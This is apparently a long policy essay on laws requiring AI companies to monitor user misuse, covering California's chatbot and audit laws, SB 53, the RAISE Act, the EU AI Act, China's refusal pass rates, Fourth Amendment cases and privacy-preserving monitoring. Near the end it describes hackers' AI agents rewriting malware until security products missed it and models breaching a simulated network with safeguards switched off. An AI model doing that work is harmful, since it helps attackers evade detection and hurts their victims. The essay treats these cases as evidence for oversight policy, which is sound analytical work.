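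AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Its detailed independence rules apply only to registered auditors, but the first audits under SB 1119 are also due on 1 January 2029. A company that commissions its first audit in 2028 may therefore be able to use an auditor whom those rules don't yet bind. SB 1119 still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but the version of section 21814 that applies does not define independence.

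### What the auditor and the Attorney General see

The auditor must report whether the company has "established and adhered to" policies and practices that comply with the law. This is close to FinCEN's proposed test for banks, which is whether a bank has established and maintained its programme. The auditor must also describe the testing behind the company's safeguards. But SB 1119 gives the auditor access to documentation, not to the chatbot's traffic, and doesn't require independent tests. An auditor could review a well-written protocol and the company's own favourable test results without checking whether the system detects a suicidal teenager. A planted test would be a natural addition, and the law doesn't prevent one.

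Under the California statute, the state's Attorney General normally gets only a summary of the audit, although the State Senate's announcement describes audit findings as going to the Attorney General. The company submits the summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit, and a company officer must attest that it is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General can request the full report "for cause", and the company may then redact trade secrets and private information if it explains what it withheld. The report stays confidential, but the company publishes a high-level summary on its website.

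A company's summary might leave out the finding that would have led the Attorney General to request the report. The Attorney General will have other sources, including a public complaints system due by 2028, but will still learn much less than the CFTC does from reading an exchange's investigation files.

The original plan gave the state a larger role, through provisions that were all later dropped. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an April draft that required annual audits. The Attorney General would have written the audit rules, received every report and published a yearly overview of compliance. Qualified researchers could have studied anonymised results.

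### Are there enough auditors?

In April, trade associations objected to the audits in a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). They argued that the market for AI audits was insufficient, and said that in Europe, platforms subject to the Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars competing for a limited pool of qualified auditors. They added that an audit needs clear standards, and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge a chatbot's psychological effect on a child. TechNet, another industry group, told the Assembly committee that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does.

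The California Society of Certified Public Accountants came closest to addressing the shortage when it told the same committee that assurance work on AI already falls within accountants' scope of practice. If that is right, thousands of firms could enter the market. The society had an interest in saying so, because it wanted its members exempted from new rules for auditors. AB 1405 largely exempted them by treating licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting standards if they follow those of their own profession.

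The legislature also reduced the demand for auditors. It replaced yearly audits with audits every two years, let one audit cover several comparable chatbots, and allowed companies to reuse a similar audit done under another law. It also exempted companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, an exemption that lasts until 2032. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide and says that nobody knows how many companies operate in the state. Few of these companies are likely to have $500 million in revenue. If 12 did, they would need about six audits a year on average, although all 12 first audits might fall in 2028.

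With so few audits, a shortage of firms seems unlikely to make the law unworkable. The Chamber's point about expertise is harder to answer. An accountant can check whether a company followed its written protocol, but may not know how to test a classifier on conversations in which teenagers hint at suicide. California avoids this problem mainly by asking auditors to check compliance with the protocol. If it later required them to measure recall, the share of such conversations that the classifier catches, there could be too few qualified firms.

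The revenue exemption also has a drawback, because some of the riskiest products may come from small companies that specialise in romantic or emotional companions, and these companies can avoid audits for at least three years after the largest ones start. They must still assess risks and run a crisis protocol, but their compliance goes unaudited during the exemption. The exemption addresses an argument made by the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, that audits would burden small firms disproportionately.

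AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not itself require any AI company to hire one. Newsom signed another auditing law, SB 813, on the same day. It sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that the governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

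### Chatbot laws in other states

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. The states usually make these protocols a precondition for offering a chatbot, as California does. The laws of California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

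The laws differ in what companies must look for and which systems they cover. Several extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, define chatbots more broadly than California does, so any system that simulates human conversation may qualify, with exceptions for business uses.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate when a user shows severe or repeated signs of crisis. If a user gets a hotline number on Monday and writes about suicide again on Tuesday, sending the same number might satisfy a bare referral duty, but Oregon requires "additional intervention" designed with clinical expertise. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. These standards govern how a company builds its system, and an expert could use them to criticise a simple keyword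 filter, but they don't set what share of users in danger the system must find.

Connecticut also regulates the product itself, banning companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Similarly, futures exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Under both rules, good monitoring does not excuse a product that is unsafe to begin with. Newsom vetoed a California bill similar to Connecticut's in 2025, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. A language model can produce almost anything with enough prompting, so the scope of Connecticut's ban depends largely on how courts interpret "capable".

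### Laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The requirement on internal use matters because chatbot laws don't cover a company whose agents work only on its own code.

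SB 53 requires a company to follow a safety framework that it largely writes itself. A company that commits in its framework to screening every request for help with biological weapons can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to do so. But SB 53 sets no minimum for monitoring users, so a framework can include little of it. The company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

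Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It places a new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the agency that fined Coinbase for its backlog of alerts. The department has staff who know how to examine a monitoring system, but the Act gives them less to enforce than the state's banking rules do.

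Illinois's SB 315 would go further on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature in June. Its audits would be twice as frequent as those California requires for companion chatbots.

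### The EU AI Act

The monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act mostly cover the AI system, not the people who use it. Article 26 applies to deployers in the narrow EU sense, such as a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the system is high-risk, the company must monitor how it operates, assign competent people to oversee it and retain any logs under the company's control for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 72, the provider, which developed the system or sells it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

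These duties would help uncover a recruitment tool that rejects too many women, but not necessarily a customer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan a fraud, since most general chatbot use is not high-risk under the Act. The duties are not yet in force, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

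Article 55 is more relevant to misuse and already applies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. A provider that never looked at how people used its model would struggle to meet these duties, so Article 55 implies some monitoring, but it sets no coverage or recall figure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

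A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and to reporting incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. For example, they have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

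The code also requires independent external evaluators in many cases, and it deals with the shortage of evaluators more directly than California does. A company that searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception prevents a shortage from blocking a release, but it also gives companies less reason to help new evaluators enter the market.

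### China's pass rates

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, contain the clearest duty to act against users. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

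A 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for the assessment, and a national standard with much the same thresholds replaced it in November 2025. The provider builds its own banks of test questions, covering 31 kinds of risk, and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content is acceptable | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
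| Model refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Training data is acceptable, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% |

The limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea that the American and European laws lack. Without it, a company could pass the other refusal test with a model that refused everything.

The required numbers are easier to meet than they look. A model that wrongly answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions passes, and by the Wilson formula its true refusal rate could be from about 92% to 97%. The provider also writes the questions, so it can train the model on very similar ones. Most importantly, the tests measure only how the model answers, so they do not show how many customers the provider catches misusing the service once it is open.

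The 2024 document treats live monitoring separately. It says providers should screen what users type and suspend service to anyone who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. They should also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, much as the CFTC requires of futures exchanges. The suspension rule is specific, but it applies only to inputs that the screening catches.

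Chinese regulators review the provider's filing and can put their own questions to the model before it opens to the public. Market entry is therefore subject to an outside check, which no American AI law has yet achieved. The system also controls speech. The first category of risk in the document is content that violates "core socialist values", including content that undermines the state's authority. A regulator elsewhere could borrow the document's sampling method and limit on wrongful refusals without adopting its list of risks.

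### Conditions that companies set for themselves

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause is stricter in one respect than any of the American laws, because it makes release depend on the quality of monitoring, while under section 22602 having a protocol is enough.

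AI companies have already tied releases to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which its own policy required them. OpenAI likewise committed in its policy to having adequate safeguards before releasing a model that it rated as highly capable in a dangerous field.

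The weakness of such conditions is that the company chooses the standard, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. Anthropic can end its pause whenever it judges its filters good enough, and no regulator has to agree. A pause on new models also does nothing about misuse of the models already on sale. Competition adds pressure to end the pause, since a rival without a similar policy can release its own model and take the customers.

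SB 53 can make a voluntary condition binding. If a large frontier developer writes into its published framework that it will not release a model until its filters catch a stated share of planted attacks, releasing the model early would violate state law. The developer could still amend the framework first, but it would have to explain the change publicly. A promise made only in an executive's essay is not binding in this way.

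### The rules compared

| Rule | Must monitoring exist? | Is there a performance standard? | Must the deployer act? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 22602 | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | No | Yes, by referring the user to a crisis service | No routine check, but companies must report yearly from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Yes, through a crisis protocol for children | Reasonable measures, with no minimum recall | Yes, by notifying a parent or connecting the child to a crisis line | Audits from 2029, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
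| Chatbot laws in other states | Yes, for suicide and self-harm, and for more in some states | Clinical or evidence-based methods in Oregon and Hawaii | Yes, with escalation in three states | No audit duty common to these laws |
| California SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's framework provides | The developer sets its own | Yes, by following the framework and reporting critical incidents | The state can enforce, but no audit is compulsory |
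| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as far as the developer's framework provides | The developer sets its own | Yes, by following the framework and reporting incidents | A state office oversees developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Indirectly, to assess risks and track incidents | No number | Yes, by reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents | The Commission can evaluate models, and the code adds external evaluators |
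| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72, from December 2027 | Yes, of high-risk systems more than of their users | No minimum recall | Yes, including suspending use if the system presents a risk | National authorities can inspect |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Numerical pass rates for the model's answers, but not for detecting misuse | Yes, including suspending users and reporting them | Yes, regulators review the service before it opens |
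| Anthropic's pause on general release | Yes, by its own choice | Anthropic decides | Yes, by withholding new models | No regulator has to approve the end of the pause |

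## Privacy and the limits on compelled monitoring

An AI company that chooses to read its users' conversations has to follow its contract with them and various privacy statutes. If a government orders the company to read those conversations, constitutional rights may apply too. In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge. It doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own initiative.

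### When a private search becomes the government's

A company can become the government's agent, however. In *Skinner v. Ry. Labor Executives' Assn* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to give workers some drug and alcohol tests and only authorised others. The Court treated both kinds of test as searches under the Fourth Amendment, partly because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and wanted to share the results. It upheld the tests, even without warrants, because impaired railway workers could endanger the public. So a compelled private search can be lawful, but the government has to justify it.

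The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) addressed the same question for online services. Yahoo and Facebook had investigated the accounts of Carsten Rosenow, who was later convicted of child sexual exploitation. He argued that federal law had turned both companies into government agents. The appeals court disagreed, because the law required them to report abuse material they found but not to look for it. De Mello Barreto quotes the court as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". One judge dissented in part, concluding after examining the companies' user agreements that one of the two had acted for the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*.

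A capacity requirement would force AI companies to search, removing the freedom not to search on which *Rosenow* relied. A legislature that wanted such a requirement would instead have to argue either that users have no constitutional privacy interest in their conversations or that the searches are reasonable.

Even when a company searches voluntarily, the police sometimes need a warrant to open what it sends them. The private search doctrine lets officers look without a warrant only at what a private party has already examined. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* describes a case in which Google reported email attachments that no employee had viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer who opened them had gone beyond Google's search. Some other appeals courts have been more lenient toward the police when software matched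 a file to a known illegal image.

That leniency is poorly suited to AI conversations, because a classifier's score means only that a new text resembles other texts, whereas a fingerprint match means that somebody has already looked at an identical image. A prosecution is probably less open to legal challenge if the AI company's staff read the conversation before referring it to the police than if the company forwarded the alert automatically.

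### What the bank cases decided

Bankers and civil libertarians challenged the Bank Secrecy Act soon after Congress passed it. They argued that a bank copying its customers' cheques under government orders was seizing those records on the government's behalf. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that keeping the records did not by itself violate customers' Fourth Amendment rights, because the banks were parties to the transactions, many had kept such records voluntarily, and the government could see the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena.

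The Court was more cautious about reports that banks had to send to the government. It held that requiring reports of cash transactions above $10,000 did not violate the banks' rights. But it did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had claimed to make such a transaction. Two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes were necessary for that majority, added that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions".

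*Shultz* is therefore a weaker precedent for AI monitoring than it first appears. It supports a duty to keep limited records that the government can obtain through legal process, but it does not establish that a company can be made to analyse everything its customers write and report whatever looks suspicious. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the Court would not hesitate to strike down a law requiring telephone companies to record every call. A duty to store every AI conversation is closer to his example than to copying cheques.

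Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered government demands for the records. Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them because they were the banks' business records and cheques were "not confidential communications". By revealing his affairs to a bank, he had taken the risk that the bank would pass the information on.

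This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine. If it applied fully to AI, the Constitution would not require the police to get a warrant for chat logs, though statutes still might.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on phone data

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records from a wireless carrier showing where a robbery suspect's phone had been, and the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. Location data reveals far more about a person than a few cheques do, and people do not really choose to share it, since they can hardly live without a phone.

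On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on an optional Google service, and that two hours of data revealed too little to matter.

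Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She wrote that people do not lose their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and it distinguished bank records without overruling *Miller*.

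*Chatrie* strengthens the case for protecting AI conversations, although it did not involve any. In March 2025, de Mello Barreto thought the weakest point in that case was that people choose to consult a chatbot, whereas a phone records its location automatically. In *Chatrie*, the Court has since protected data from a service that users had to switch on. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision may also affect warrants for the identities of people who searched Google for particular words. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court had held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches (Fallon, 2026). That reasoning might also deny protection to questions typed into a chatbot, but it is now harder to defend.

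Companies can also stop holding the data that warrants seek. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer warrants of this kind. An AI company that faced heavy demands for its logs might similarly redesign its service to avoid keeping them.

### What US statutes let companies do

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists several exceptions. A company may monitor communications with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of its business, or to protect its own rights and property. It may also disclose them to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

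Companies usually rely on consent, which they claim to obtain through their privacy policies. Lawyers often question whether a policy that few people read is enough. An AI company can also argue that it isn't intercepting anything, because the user sent the message to the company's own model.

These exceptions permit monitoring and disclosure but don't require either. They also wouldn't settle the constitutional question if Congress required monitoring. A user who accepts a company's terms has agreed to monitoring by the company, which is not obviously the same as agreeing to a search ordered by the government. *Chatrie* supports this distinction, since users did not lose their rights against the police by accepting Google's prompts.

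### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids authorities from making online intermediaries monitor all the information they transmit or store, or actively look for signs of illegal activity. Under Article 7, companies that search voluntarily and in good faith do not lose their immunity from liability just because they searched. As in *Rosenow*, the law treats a voluntary search differently from a compelled one.

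A government can still order a company to look for something specific. In a 2019 case brought by the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could order Facebook to remove copies of a defamatory post. The order could also cover posts with essentially the same content, as long as Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. Software can find near-copies of a known post, but recognising every new request for help with a crime requires judging what the user means, so a duty to find such requests would be much closer to general monitoring.

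The ban on general monitoring is compatible with the largest platforms' duty to reduce risk because the platforms can choose how to reduce it. A platform with terrorist content might change its recommendations, hire more moderators or match uploads against known propaganda. The European Commission can find these efforts inadequate, but it cannot order the platform to examine every post. This choice means little if examining every post is the only method that works, because a platform facing a large fine may then do so without being ordered to.

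Article 8 may not protect chatbot users. It covers services that transmit or store information provided by users, and a chatbot also writes its own answers, so its legal category is open to argument. But a law compelling AI companies to keep or scan every conversation would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to retain records of everybody's calls and messages for between six months and two years. Although the records did not include what people had said, the Court found that storing them was in itself a serious interference with privacy, whereas in *Shultz* storage alone had invaded no right.

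### The dispute over private messages

The EU's dispute over scanning private messages shows how much resistance a monitoring duty can face, even when it targets child sexual abuse. European law protects the confidentiality of messages so strictly that a messaging company needs legal permission even to scan them voluntarily. Since 2021, companies have relied on a temporary exemption for detecting child sexual abuse. Legislators extended it once, to 3 April 2026, while they negotiated a permanent law.

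The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order services to scan for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. Critics, who called it "chat control", objected most to its effect on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. To comply with an order, a company using this encryption would have had to weaken it or scan messages on users' phones before they were sent.

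The European Parliament responded in 2023 with a position that limited orders to suspected people or groups and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments also dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent, so neither of the two bodies that had to agree on the law wanted to compel companies to scan everybody's messages. A proposal to scan every AI conversation for a wider and vaguer list of crimes would presumably meet at least as much opposition.

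### Bank record or private letter?

An AI conversation is like a bank record because the company takes part in it. A postal service can deliver a letter without opening it, but an AI company has to process a user's words to answer them, and its terms usually warn that staff may review conversations. The company also provides the help a criminal wants, much as a bank moves the money. If someone writes to a friend for advice on making nerve gas, the danger depends on what the friend knows, which the postal service doesn't control. An AI company does control what information its model has and how it replies, so it can reasonably be expected to check how people use its product.

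The case for treating chatbot conversations like private letters rests on what people write in them. A payment record shows that someone paid a clinic $200, but a conversation may contain the diagnosis, the fear that preceded it and a draft of what to tell the family. People also try out thoughts that they would never act on, and some use chatbots as companions or diaries. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails more protection than business records, even though the companies that carry emails could read them. *Chatrie* supports the same view of private material on a company's servers. It is hard to see why a diary that deserves protection in an online document should lose it because the software replies.

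Text that a user sends to an AI company can be compared to a letter or a bank record. The letter is the better comparison for deciding what the government may obtain, because the harm to privacy comes from exposing the contents. The bank record is better for deciding what the company may check itself, because the company has to process the text to provide the service. Both comparisons apply to compulsory monitoring, because the company checks the text and the government decides what it checks for.

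The answer may also depend on the product. A log of the files an agent opens and the programs it runs looks much like a list of transactions. A legislature could require companies to keep such logs while giving stronger protection to conversations with a companion chatbot. Some logs would still be sensitive, such as those of an agent sorting someone's medical records.

### De Mello Barreto's narrower regime

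De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that could make compelled monitoring more defensible than a general duty to watch everyone. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Companies could not send the government conversations in bulk unless the system had flagged them. They would have to delete the collected data by a deadline unless a warrant preserved it.

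Law enforcement could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it revealed another crime. Independent boards would check that the monitoring had not spread to other subjects, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. He presents these as possible safeguards, some of which may prove unnecessary. He also argues that clear rules could protect privacy better than the present arrangement, in which each company interprets its own policies and may hand over too much when officials ask.

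The limits on subject matter and government access follow the reasoning in *Shultz* closely. But even a scan for only a few subjects has to cover every conversation. A court could accept that the risk of catastrophe justifies the search, as the danger on the railways did in *Skinner*, or it could object that nearly all the people searched had given no reason for suspicion.

### Mistakes and secrecy

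If the list of harms is narrowed and error rates stay the same, a larger share of alerts will be false. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 100,000 was harmful and about 0.9% of alerts were correct. Suppose only 1 in a million involves catastrophic misuse. With the same coverage and error rates, the system would flag about 7 real cases a day along with 8,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 0.1% of its alerts would be correct. For 10% of alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 65 of the 8 million harmless conversations it examines each day, or about 1 in 120,000. A specialised classifier might manage this, but a legislature should want evidence that it can before making monitoring compulsory.

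Virologists and security researchers would also set off a disproportionate share of the false alarms, because their work requires asking questions that look alarming. The ban on bulk transfers would keep the government from seeing most harmless conversations, but company staff could still read the flagged ones. At 8,000 false alerts a day, staff would read about 2.9 million harmless conversations a year.

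A person whom a monitoring system wrongly flags may never find out. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes this problem in banks that use AI to monitor customers. The system may flag a customer because of patterns across many transactions, so there is no single decision to challenge. Even the bank's staff may find the model hard to understand, and rules against tipping off customers keep the reasons for a flag secret. Biases in the training data can also make the system flag some groups more often.

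The right to sue in De Mello Barreto's regime is a weak remedy here, because it covers improper access and sharing, not honest mistakes, and people cannot sue over something they never learn about. The regime would be stronger if it required delayed notice. Under US wiretap law, people named in a wiretap order normally receive notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends. A similar rule could let investigators work in secret at first and still give an innocent user a chance to correct the record.

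### Chilled speech and expanding purposes

People may avoid lawful subjects if they think the government is watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance became public. Monitoring AI use could similarly discourage people from asking how a disease spreads or how to leave an extremist group.

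The study does not show how much harm a narrow AI law would do, because Snowden revealed secret surveillance on a huge scale, while AI companies already tell users that they monitor for misuse. Nobody seems to have measured the relevant effect, which is the additional chilling effect of making that monitoring compulsory. A short published list of reportable subjects would probably frighten fewer people than a general duty to report anything suspicious, but only if users believed the list was complete.

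People would have some reason to doubt that a narrow AI monitoring law would stay narrow. The duties under the Bank Secrecy Act began with keeping records and reporting cash transactions, then expanded to reporting suspicious activity, and each addition had a serious justification. Lawmakers would face the same pressure to expand an AI monitoring law after the first terrible crime it did not cover. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, for instance, would probably fall outside a list limited to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

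The limit on how the data is used would be hardest to maintain when monitoring for weapons uncovered a different danger. If a reviewer investigating a possible biological weapon found a credible plan to murder someone, few people would want the police to ignore it. The law could allow an exception for imminent threats to life while forbidding use of the data for drug offences, immigration enforcement or tax. Without an explicit exception, officials and courts would have to improvise one, which might be much broader. The legislature could also change the limit later, however carefully it was written.

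Deletion deadlines would also limit lookbacks. Planted tests would still work because they use invented conversations. An operator could keep a small random sample of real conversations for auditors under strict access rules, but the sample would be of little use for finding very rare harms.

### Monitoring that exposes less

Technical methods can reduce how much of users' conversations anyone reads. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses AI to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see descriptions of groups instead of individual chats. This can help reveal a spam campaign run through many accounts, but it is less suited to finding one person working alone on a weapon, because a group small enough to describe that person would not protect their privacy.

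A classifier sealed inside an enclave protects unflagged conversations better, since only the alerts come out. This might also help in court, because the Supreme Court has held that a chemical test showing only whether a powder is cocaine is not a search, as it reveals nothing else that is private. But if 99 of every 100 alerts are wrong, they mostly reveal lawful conversations, so the comparison would hold only if the classifier almost never made mistakes. Even a correct alert may reveal a lawful conversation, since asking about a dangerous pathogen, unlike possessing cocaine, is usually legal.

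Homomorphic encryption, which lets computers process data without decrypting it, offers stronger privacy but makes enforcement harder. De Mello Barreto notes that some companies are working on it for AI models. In the usual design, only the user holds the key. The company could run a misuse classifier on the encrypted conversation, but it would need the user to decrypt the result, which a user planning an attack has no reason to do.

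Apple's experience suggests that better cryptography doesn't answer the objection that monitoring built for one purpose will be extended to others. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photographs on users' phones against fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photographs to its cloud. Cryptography would have prevented Apple's staff from seeing any matches until an account had about 30. Researchers soon produced harmless images that the software confused with others, and critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list of fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

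An enclave could make such additions easier to notice. If the operator published a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the classifier, outsiders could check which version was running and see when it changed. They would still need an independent board or auditor to inspect the new version and report whether it searched for anything the law did not allow.

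## The argument for requiring auditable monitoring of AI, premise by premise

The argument for making AI companies monitor their users, and for letting outsiders test the monitoring, has five premises:

1. People can do serious harm with the help of AI services.
2. The companies behind those services are well placed to see it.
3. Without a legal duty, the companies will monitor too little.
4. Outsiders can check whether the monitoring works.
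5. The benefits of a duty exceed its costs, even though some users will move to models that nobody monitors.

Some premises have much better evidence than others. A law weaker than a full monitoring duty does not need all of the premises.

### Serious harm through AI services

Most of the evidence that criminals use AI comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The hackers also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, suspected affiliates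 of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its business customers.

Less dramatic misuse is more common. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

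A sceptic could reply that spies and extortionists did all of this before chatbots existed. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, and nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

Tests in which a model works alone avoid part of this problem, because no skilled human is helping. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Until April, no model had completed even AISI's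 simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfiguration gave the models extra access at the start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the harder "elite" ones.

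The first premise is sound, at least for hacking. Because the safeguards were off, Zero Energy is a good guide to what OpenAI's safeguards have to prevent, though not to what a criminal can do with ChatGPT today. A model can also do serious harm without beating the best-defended targets, since many hospitals, schools and small firms have weak defences.

### Who can see the misuse

An AI company has the text of a request before it answers, while the police and the victim usually learn of a crime only afterwards. But several companies may handle the same request. Suppose a patient gets the dental assistant described earlier to write malware. The software firm that built the assistant may know the patient's name, and can tell that writing malware is outside the assistant's purpose. Anthropic, which developed the underlying model, is better at recognising malware and can compare the request with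 those of other customers. Google, which owns the computers, can cut off the whole account.

Knowing who a customer is does not always reveal misuse. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen API key, a password that lets software use an AI service, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An identity check on the account would have found an honest business. Only the content of the requests, or a change in the account's pattern of use, could have revealed the attackers.

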